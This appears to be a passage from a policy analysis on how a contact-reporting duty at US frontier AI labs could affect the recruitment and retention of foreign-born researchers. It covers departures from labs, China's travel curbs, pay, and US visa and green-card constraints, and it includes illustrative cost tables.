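Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 percent went to three American competitors: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Some of the others started companies. One of them, David Silver, led the AlphaGo project and now runs a start-up in London.

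Google DeepMind is also a rare example of a lab where a restrictive rule coincided with more departures. By April 2025, it had introduced a tougher internal review of research papers and a six-month delay for some of the most sensitive ones, to stop competitors from benefiting. Researchers who had joined to do open science had reason to resent these rules. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the lab's decline in recruiting coincided with them.

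But other things changed at the same time. Current and former staff blamed the departures on low morale, the shift from long-term science to commercial products, and generous offers from competitors. Where the researchers went also makes the publication rules look less important. Someone who left mainly to publish freely would be more likely to choose a university than Anthropic or OpenAI, and Yao wrote in 2025 that core AI researchers no longer write papers.

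Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* notes that one major departure can lead to others, because the most sought-after researchers attract colleagues. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. If a well-known Chinese-origin researcher resigned over a contact-reporting duty, some colleagues who would otherwise have tolerated it might follow. The number of resignations could then overstate how many researchers strongly objected to the duty.

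According to Axios, top researchers choosing a lab weigh money, computing power, the company's chances of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders to use power responsibly. A contact-reporting duty would mostly affect the last of these. Researchers who trust the leaders may see the duty as a sensible precaution, while those who already have doubts may see it as confirming them.

### The cost of going first

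Because rivals are the most common destination, a lab's losses would depend heavily on whether those rivals had the same contact-reporting duty. In a hypothetical example, five equally attractive US labs each employ 300 foreign-born researchers, of whom 30 leave in a normal year. At each lab, another 30 would dislike the duty enough to move to a similar lab without one. If every lab had the duty, only five of those 30 would give up frontier-lab work or leave the country.

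| Foreign-born researchers in one year (illustrative) | No lab has the duty | One lab has it | All five labs have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave that lab for the usual reasons | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Leave it over the duty for another of the five labs | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Leave it over the duty for a university, a smaller company or another country | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total leaving that lab** | **30** | **60** | **35** |
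| **Lost to all five labs together because of the duty** | **0** | **0** | **25** |

Departures double at a lab that adopts the duty alone, but rise by only a sixth at each lab if all five adopt it. No manager would want to go first, even one who thought the duty was worth having, so a lab's refusal to adopt it would be weak evidence of how much its staff would mind.

The result for the country, in the bottom row, is nearly the opposite. When one lab acts alone, the people who object go to work for its competitors, but when all the labs act together, 25 people leave the labs altogether, and some of those might go to China. So the arrangement that hurts each lab least is the one that could benefit a foreign rival. A government that set a common standard would spare the labs the disadvantage of going first, but it would also remove the easiest way for an unhappy researcher to stay in American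 frontier AI.

The exact figures matter less than the assumption that most researchers who object to the rule would rather change employers than leave the country or the field. Zeki's data make this plausible, though they cover all staff and track departures from only one lab. The assumption is least likely to hold for a lab that offers something its rivals can't match, such as shares that may soon be worth a lot of money. Such a lab could adopt the rule first and lose fewer researchers. Some researchers might also stay because they expect the other labs to copy the rule within a year.

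A growing lab could lose more people to weaker recruiting than to extra departures. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left. If its foreign-born staff followed the same pattern, a 10 percent fall in accepted offers would reduce their number as much as a 57 percent rise in departures. At Anthropic's ratio of 22 to one, the same fall would have the same effect as departures more than tripling. A lab could make more offers to fill the gap, but they would go to candidates it ranked lower.

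### What China offers and what it restricts

Chinese labs can offer returning researchers senior positions. The Yao who joined Tencent became its chief AI scientist, and nine of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's group became founders, company leaders or professors. The work is also more attractive than it was, and returning researchers can do it in their first language. Some Chinese companies also offer high pay.

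But returning to China has become riskier for the most valuable people. In March 2025, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that DeepSeek employees began handing in their passports at about the same time. By May 2026, government agencies were requiring leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any trip abroad (originally reported in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). China had long imposed such limits on academics and executives of state companies.

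In September the restrictions began to apply to some families. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. The report does not describe a total ban, and it is unclear how many families the rule covers.

These travel limits began partly as a reporting duty. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, some Chinese AI engineers who previously only had to report foreign travel plans now need permission to go. If an American lab asks a researcher from China only to report contacts and trips, the researcher may remember this and suspect that the lab will later require permission too. That suspicion would have some basis, since Directive 3 already requires US clearance holders to get approval for private foreign travel.

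A separate regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 allows Chinese authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules on exporting technology in a way that may endanger its industrial or technological security. This clause sets no time limit, and officials need not tell a person about the ban if doing so could affect national security (Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). Under another clause, Chinese citizens who break the law abroad in ways that harm national security can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return.

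How far China's travel curbs reach depends on how officials use them. Song and Guan, writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, point out that the technology clause requires an actual violation, so a person's job or employer alone cannot trigger it. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, is more worried. He said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials could easily adjust vague definitions of security offences. The Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL (2026) found no reported use of the technology clause by 6 November.

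These measures make Beijing a less obvious alternative for a Chinese researcher in San Francisco who dislikes having to describe their friendships on a reporting form. In a senior job there, they might need permission to take a family holiday in Thailand. Officials reportedly choose whom to restrict by their importance to China's AI ambitions, so the limits would be strictest for the researchers American labs most want to keep. A junior engineer who moved back might face no limits.

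Founding a company in China has also become harder to combine with an international career. In April 2026, Chinese agencies told Moonshot and other leading AI firms to refuse American investment unless they had clearance, according to The Next Web. The government also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a company that began in China and moved to Singapore, and barred Manus's founders from leaving China. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) suggests that such moves could make it harder for Chinese companies to attract and keep top staff. It quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. The same advice could apply to an American lab considering a contact-reporting duty.

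China's exit restrictions may lead some researchers to move to the United States. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that ambitious researchers in China may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay or leave, before they become important enough to need permission. If more of them leave early, American labs could hire some of them, provided they can get visas. Nearly all their family and friends would still be in China, so a duty to report relationships would burden them more than almost anyone else.

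China's new rules also make visits home a less reliable measure of a chilling effect. If Chinese citizens at an American lab visit home less after it introduces contact reporting, the reporting duty could be the cause, but since September 2026 they might also stay away for fear of being unable to leave China again. To tell the difference, the lab would need to ask people why they cancelled trips, or compare them with Chinese staff at a lab that doesn't require reporting.

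### Europe, Canada and elsewhere

Researchers who object to a reporting duty but don't want to live in China could move to a third country, though few Chinese-origin researchers seem to have done so. Only three of the 100 in Sheehan and Zhuang's group did. More could follow if every large American lab adopted the same reporting rule, because until now researchers have had little reason to move overseas to avoid one.

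Europe has more to offer AI researchers than it did in 2019. Silver's London start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round and is now worth $5.1 billion. Zeki found that Google DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Anthropic and the French lab Mistral AI gained the most.

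Anthropic's success there shows that moving to Europe might not free a researcher from a contact-reporting duty. Many of the best AI jobs in London, Paris and Zurich are with American companies, which could apply the duty in every office. A researcher who moved from California to London but stayed with the same company might escape US visa problems and still have to file the same reports. The researcher would have to join a European company or a university to avoid the duty.

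In Asia outside China, local companies such as Sakana AI in Japan and Sarvam AI in India are winning a larger share of new hires. Singapore may suit Chinese researchers who want to stay close to home, but Manus shows that Beijing can still exert power over a company's founders after the company moves there.

Canada is close to the United States and has strong universities, and Flynn and colleagues found that Chinese doctoral students who avoided America became more likely to choose other English-speaking countries. But it is harder to judge how many researchers have left American AI labs for Canada, because no one seems to have published a count.

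## Pay, visas and residence as reasons to stay or leave

A contact-reporting duty would probably have little effect on the hiring and retention of foreign-born researchers who can lose a job without losing the right to live in the United States. A frontier lab can spend more than a million dollars a year on its average employee, and a few hours of forms look trivial next to that. The duty could matter more to researchers on work visas. They may have an added reason to stay in a job because their right to live in the country depends on it, but a mistake on a form could threaten both the job and that right.

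Even a very important concern may not affect a researcher's choice between two labs. US visa law, for example, is the same at OpenAI as at Google, so it can influence whether a researcher works in the United States but usually not which lab they choose there. If two labs also pay about the same, something as small as a reporting form could determine which one the researcher chooses.

### What frontier labs pay

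Anthropic's stock-market filings give a rare figure for staff costs across a whole lab. Employees cost the company an average of about $107,000 each per month in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year, according to Kabir (2026) in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. Stock made up $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion quarterly total for 5,300 employees, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*. The remaining $600 million or so, equivalent to about $450,000 per person per year, covered salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

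These averages are a poor guide to a typical researcher's pay. They include lawyers and sales staff, who may earn less than researchers, and a few huge stock grants can raise an average substantially. The accounting cost of stock also generally depends on its value when the company granted it, so people who joined early may have gained far more than the filing suggests.

The largest offers go to very few people. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that some top OpenAI researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. To stop people from joining Safe Superintelligence, a rival start-up, OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra stock worth $20 million or more. These figures are from mid-2025 and apply to people a competitor was already trying to hire.

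Labs pay high salaries partly because skilled people are scarce. The Council of Economic Advisers found that job postings for AI software skills grew by about 32 percent a year between 2015 and 2022, while relevant software doctorates grew by about 3 percent a year. A researcher who dislikes a reporting rule therefore has a good chance of finding another well-paid job.

Pay doesn't fully explain where researchers go. Nolan, citing data from the investment firm SignalFire, reports that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the employees it hired in the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, even though OpenAI was making some of the largest known offers. Anthropic's staff praised its intellectual culture and the freedom it gave researchers. But some may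 have expected its stock to rise faster, so money could still have been a large part of the reason.

Anthropic's workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to 杨, so at least four in five employees had been there for less than two years. Technology companies commonly hand over stock grants in stages over about four years, so most of these employees would probably lose part of their grant by leaving.

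### From a student visa to a first job

Many foreign researchers reach American labs by first studying in the US on an F-1 visa. After graduating, they can work for one to three years under Optional Practical Training (OPT). O'Brien (2026), in *Closing America's Front Door*, reports that more college-educated professionals enter the US workforce through OPT each year than through any work visa, and that people on OPT account for most H-1B applications.

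In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging universities $70,000 the first time they recommend a student for OPT and $30,000 for each later recommendation. A university would typically pay $100,000 for a science graduate who used all three years. The fees were still a proposal when public comments closed on 9 November. O'Brien, who works for a think tank that favors skilled immigration, expects the fees to essentially destroy the program.

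A frontier lab could easily afford $100,000 for a researcher it wanted, but the university would have to pay. If universities stopped recommending students, labs would lose many candidates before they read a contact-reporting policy.

Another change is already final. Students could previously stay as long as their studies lasted, but Faegre Drinker's *DHS Final Rule Ending Duration of Status Effective September 15, 2026* (2026) explains that they now get a fixed period and need an extension if they take longer. The rule also limits changes of program and shortens the grace period after studies end. A doctoral student whose research runs over therefore has one more application to file.

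### The H-1B and the O-1

The H-1B is the usual next step. The government issues 65,000 of these visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). When demand exceeds supply, a selection process usually called the lottery decides which employers may apply, so an excellent researcher with a willing employer can still miss out. Universities are exempt from the cap, so it is easier for a researcher who wasn't selected to work at one.

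In September 2025 President Trump announced a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. Federal judge Leo Sorokin struck down the fee in June 2026 after 20 states sued, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. On 24 July an appeals court refused to pause the ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

In September 2026 the administration renewed the fee and added other restrictions, according to Anderson (2026) in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*. In late October, Rahman described the original fee as blocked in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, and mentioned a separate proposal to charge $103,265 for some applications. It is unclear whether an employer applying in December would have to pay.

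The $100,000 fee is slightly less than Anthropic spends on an average employee in a month. It would hurt a university or a small start-up much more. Uncertainty about the rules may bother researchers more than the cost, since a lab can pay the fee but can't promise that the rules will stay the same.

The H-1B may also be less important to frontier labs than the public debate suggests. Rahman reports that Anthropic had 219 approved H-1B workers between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. Even if all of them still worked there, they would make up only about 4 percent of its staff. More employees than that probably depend on their job for residence, because some will be on OPT or other visas.

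The O-1 visa has no annual cap or lottery. It is for people with "extraordinary ability", so it suits researchers with prizes or widely cited papers, but it may be harder to get for someone who has spent years on unpublished work inside a lab. An O-1 worker also needs a sponsor, and in most cases would have to find a new sponsor after losing the job.

### Waiting for permanent residence

A green card makes a researcher much less dependent on an employer. Top researchers usually apply in the EB-1 category, which covers outstanding academic researchers and people with extraordinary ability, or in EB-2, which covers people with advanced degrees. No country can normally account for more than about 7 percent of these green cards in a year, so applicants from China and India wait much longer than others.

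The State Department publishes cutoff dates for green cards, and a person can receive one only if their place in the queue dates from before the cutoff. NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026) gives the cutoffs for November 2026.

| Country of birth | EB-1 cutoff | Wait so far | EB-2 cutoff | Wait so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 August 2023 | over 3 years | 1 October 2021 | 5 years |
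| India | 1 February 2023 | nearly 4 years | 1 November 2013 | 13 years |
| Most other countries | none | none | 1 April 2025 | 19 months |

The cutoff dates for India did not move in December, according to Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026). These dates show how long people now at the front of the queue have waited, and someone joining today could wait longer.

The wait in the green card queue depends on country of birth, not citizenship. A researcher born in Shanghai who later became Canadian normally still waits with applicants from China. Many of the people with the most foreign relatives to report will therefore spend the longest dependent on a visa. Indian researchers get less attention in the debate about contact reporting, but the EB-2 queue could tie them to an employer for much longer than it would Chinese researchers.

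The faster EB-1 route has become less reliable. Approval rates for EB-1A, a subcategory in which people with extraordinary ability can apply without an employer, fell from 75 percent near the end of the Biden administration to 32 percent by mid-2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Visa category that paved Melania’s path to US citizenship sees ‘huge decline’* (2026). Officials may have become stricter, and more people with weak cases may have applied as other routes became harder. These rates cover all fields, and leading AI researchers might do better than average.

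Employers can also lose their ability to help. Rahman reports that the administration suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the labor certification program, which is required for many employer-sponsored green cards. An employee of one of those companies could have a perfect record and still be unable to proceed with a green card application.

Political influence can also work in researchers' favor. In June 2026 the administration eased a new green-card policy after lobbying by technology and AI companies, according to IBTimes UK's *An Unreported Lobbying Blitz Allegedly Made Trump Reverse His Own Immigration Policy* (2026). The change exempted people who bring economic benefits or serve the national interest, which could include many AI researchers. But the exemption depends on officials' judgment, so researchers would find it hard to rely on when making plans.

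### Refusals and delays

In April 2025 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the US government had refused a green card to his colleague Kai Chen. Chen was a Canadian who had lived in the United States for 12 years and worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 model. Chen planned to keep working for the company from Vancouver.

One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a refusal can affect someone from a friendly country and that a lab can sometimes keep an employee who has to leave the United States. Keeping such an employee would be harder at a lab with tight security, where staff might be able to use the most sensitive systems only from certain buildings. Such a lab is also more likely to have a contact-reporting duty.

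A court victory may not help immigrants quickly. *Court ruling fails to end wait for thousands of immigrants stuck abroad* (Martínez-Beltrán, 2026) reports that a judge struck down a ban on immigrant visas for people from 75 countries, but that applicants remained stuck. Neither the ban nor the report was specific to AI researchers, but a researcher who visits family abroad can reasonably worry about getting back.

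Anthropic warned investors in an October 2026 filing that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", according to Rahman. Companies list many unlikely events in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. It still gives foreign staff another reason to care who might read their contact reports.

Visa applicants already give the government a lot of personal information. The standard form for a temporary visa asks for their parents' names, and since 2025 H-1B applicants have had to make their social media profiles public. Some researchers may therefore see a lab's contact-reporting form as just more paperwork. But a visa form doesn't normally ask about every close friend, and repeated questions about foreign ties may make people more anxious.

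### What researchers say matters to them

*Skilled and Mobile* (2021), by Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues, is the best-known survey on where AI researchers want to live. It drew 524 responses, a rate of about 17 percent, from researchers with papers at two leading conferences in 2019. Professional opportunities were the most common reason for choosing a country, followed by lifestyle and culture, the political climate, and personal relationships. Just under half said a country's immigration policies were important to them.

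Good work came first in these answers, which fits the view that a reporting form is a minor concern. But the survey asked about choosing countries, and a researcher who wants to live in the United States can still choose among several labs. "Political climate" could refer to anything from elections to wars, so it reveals little about suspicion. The survey also predates the current visa rules, the largest pay offers and the rise of China's leading AI companies.

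Surveys on whether researchers feel under suspicion have mostly covered university scientists. Sheehan and Zhuang cite one from 2021 in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. That figure suggests many would be wary of questions about foreign ties, but it doesn't measure how much pay they would give up to avoid them.

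People's stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. Somebody who leaves over an insult may tell an interviewer they left for a better research opportunity, and somebody who moves for money may say they moved on principle. The experiment with hypothetical job offers described earlier would avoid part of this problem, especially if the offers also varied in visa support.

### How visa dependence cuts both ways

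Researchers whose visas depend on their employer find it harder to leave a lab, because a new employer has to file its own petition and may have to restart part of the green-card process.

H-1B workers can usually manage a planned job change. They can find a new job first and may be able to start as soon as the new employer files the petition. Being fired is much riskier because they have no new sponsor lined up.

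Under a rule in force since 2017, workers on H-1B, O-1 and several other visas can stay for up to 60 days after a job ends, or until their authorized stay ends if that comes first. They can use this grace period only once per authorized stay, and it does not itself allow them to work (Shen, 2026, *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*). Sixty days is a short time to interview, agree on terms and have an employer prepare a petition, even for someone in great demand.

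On 11 September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed ending the 60-day grace period that workers on H-1B and other visas have after losing a job. Affected workers would have to leave the United States as soon as their employment ended, according to *Trump administration proposes ending H-1B grace period after job loss* (Reuters, 2026). *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that the government could begin to remove some of them immediately. The proposal had a two-month comment period, and the 60-day grace period still applies unless the department adopts a final rule.

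Shen, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, an employers' lobby, says that without the grace period a fired worker might have to either apply at once for visitor status or leave and wait abroad. If the worker applied, officials could not approve a new employer's petition until they had approved the visitor application. The Chamber wants the proposal withdrawn and has reason to stress its drawbacks, but the sequence it describes follows from existing procedure.

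Visa holders who fear dismissal under a contact-reporting duty could respond in opposite ways. Some would keep quiet and stay, because their visas make any change risky. Others would move to a lab without the duty while they could still choose when to leave. Researchers who had forgotten to report a friend would also have more to lose by admitting it, which could make the reports less complete and the duty less useful for security.

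Some visa holders may stay only until they get a green card, so their resignations could come years after the lab introduced the duty. A lab could check for this by tracking how many people leave in the year after they become permanent residents, and seeing whether that number rises once the duty is in place.

### Comparing hours, pay and the risk of losing status

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher who earns $1 million a year can choose between a lab with a contact-reporting duty and one without. The researcher has 27 relationships to report, as in the earlier example, so the first year's reports take nine hours. At about $500 an hour, that time is worth $4,500.

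In the earlier example, the chance of overlooking at least one of the 27 relationships was 42 percent. Suppose labs discover one in ten of these cases. A lenient lab fires one in ten of the people it catches, and a strict lab fires all of them. The chance of losing the job is then 0.42 percent at the lenient lab and 4.2 percent at the strict one.

If fired researchers find another US job at the same pay after two months, they lose about $167,000. If they have to leave the country, they take a job that pays $400,000 and lose $600,000 a year for five years, or $3 million. A US citizen can always stay, but an H-1B worker has to leave half the time. Being fired therefore costs the H-1B worker about $1.58 million on average.

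| Average cost of the duty in its first year (illustrative) | H-1B worker | US citizen with the same contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on reports | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Risk of being fired, lenient lab | $6,700 | $700 |
| Risk of being fired, strict lab | $66,500 | $7,000 |
| **Total, lenient lab** | **$11,200** | **$5,200** |
| **Total, strict lab** | **$71,000** | **$11,500** |

If the lab with the reporting duty pays 10 percent more, the extra $100,000 is more than any total in the table, which supports the view that the duty matters little compared with pay. But if that lab pays only 5 percent more, the H-1B worker is better off at the other lab, while the citizen is still better off taking the higher salary.

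Doubling the hours would add only $4,500, whereas moving from the lenient lab to the strict one adds about $60,000 for the H-1B worker. The most important assumptions are how the company treats mistakes, what happens to a researcher who loses the job, and how likely the company is to discover an omission. Nobody knows how likely discovery would be, but if the company found half of all omissions instead of a tenth, the cost of the risk would be five times as high.

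A change in visa law could have a large effect even if the lab changed nothing. Suppose ending the grace period raised the fired H-1B worker's chance of having to leave the country from 50 to 80 percent. The H-1B worker's total cost at the strict lab would rise to about $107,000, more than the 10 percent pay difference, while the citizen's would stay at $11,500.

The duty would cost less after the first year. With six new or changed relationships to report, the chance of missing at least one is about 11 percent, and the H-1B worker's total cost at the strict lab falls to about $19,000 under the original assumptions. The pay difference would continue every year, so the duty might deter a new recruit more than someone who had already completed the first round of reports.

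Citizens could lose more than the table shows. If a researcher's unvested stock had risen by $1 million since the company granted it, a researcher who was fired would lose that gain, whatever their citizenship. At the strict lab, this would add $42,000 to the average cost for both people in the example. A green-card holder would be in much the same position as the citizen, since losing a job would not normally end their right to stay.

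Averages also understate fear. Many people would pay more than $66,500 to avoid a 4 percent chance of being fired and perhaps having to take their children out of school and leave the country. The example assigns no dollar value to being insulted or handing over a parent's details, though the physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic partly over public statements that involved no paperwork or threat to a visa. It also leaves out the risk of keeping the job but losing access, as foreign staff did under the June 2026 order.

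A lab could reduce the largest burden in the example without removing any questions from its form. It could promise not to punish honest omissions, and it could keep paying people while it investigates suspicious ones. If it decided to dismiss a visa holder, it could give several months' notice so that the person had time to find a new sponsor.

Labs can afford to pay researchers through a long notice period. Nolan reports that Google DeepMind has paid some researchers their normal salaries for six to 12 months, with no active work, to keep them from joining competitors. A lab would need legal advice before doing the same for visa holders, because immigration officials might not treat someone who is paid but not working as still employed. It would probably be safer for the person to keep doing less sensitive work during the notice period.
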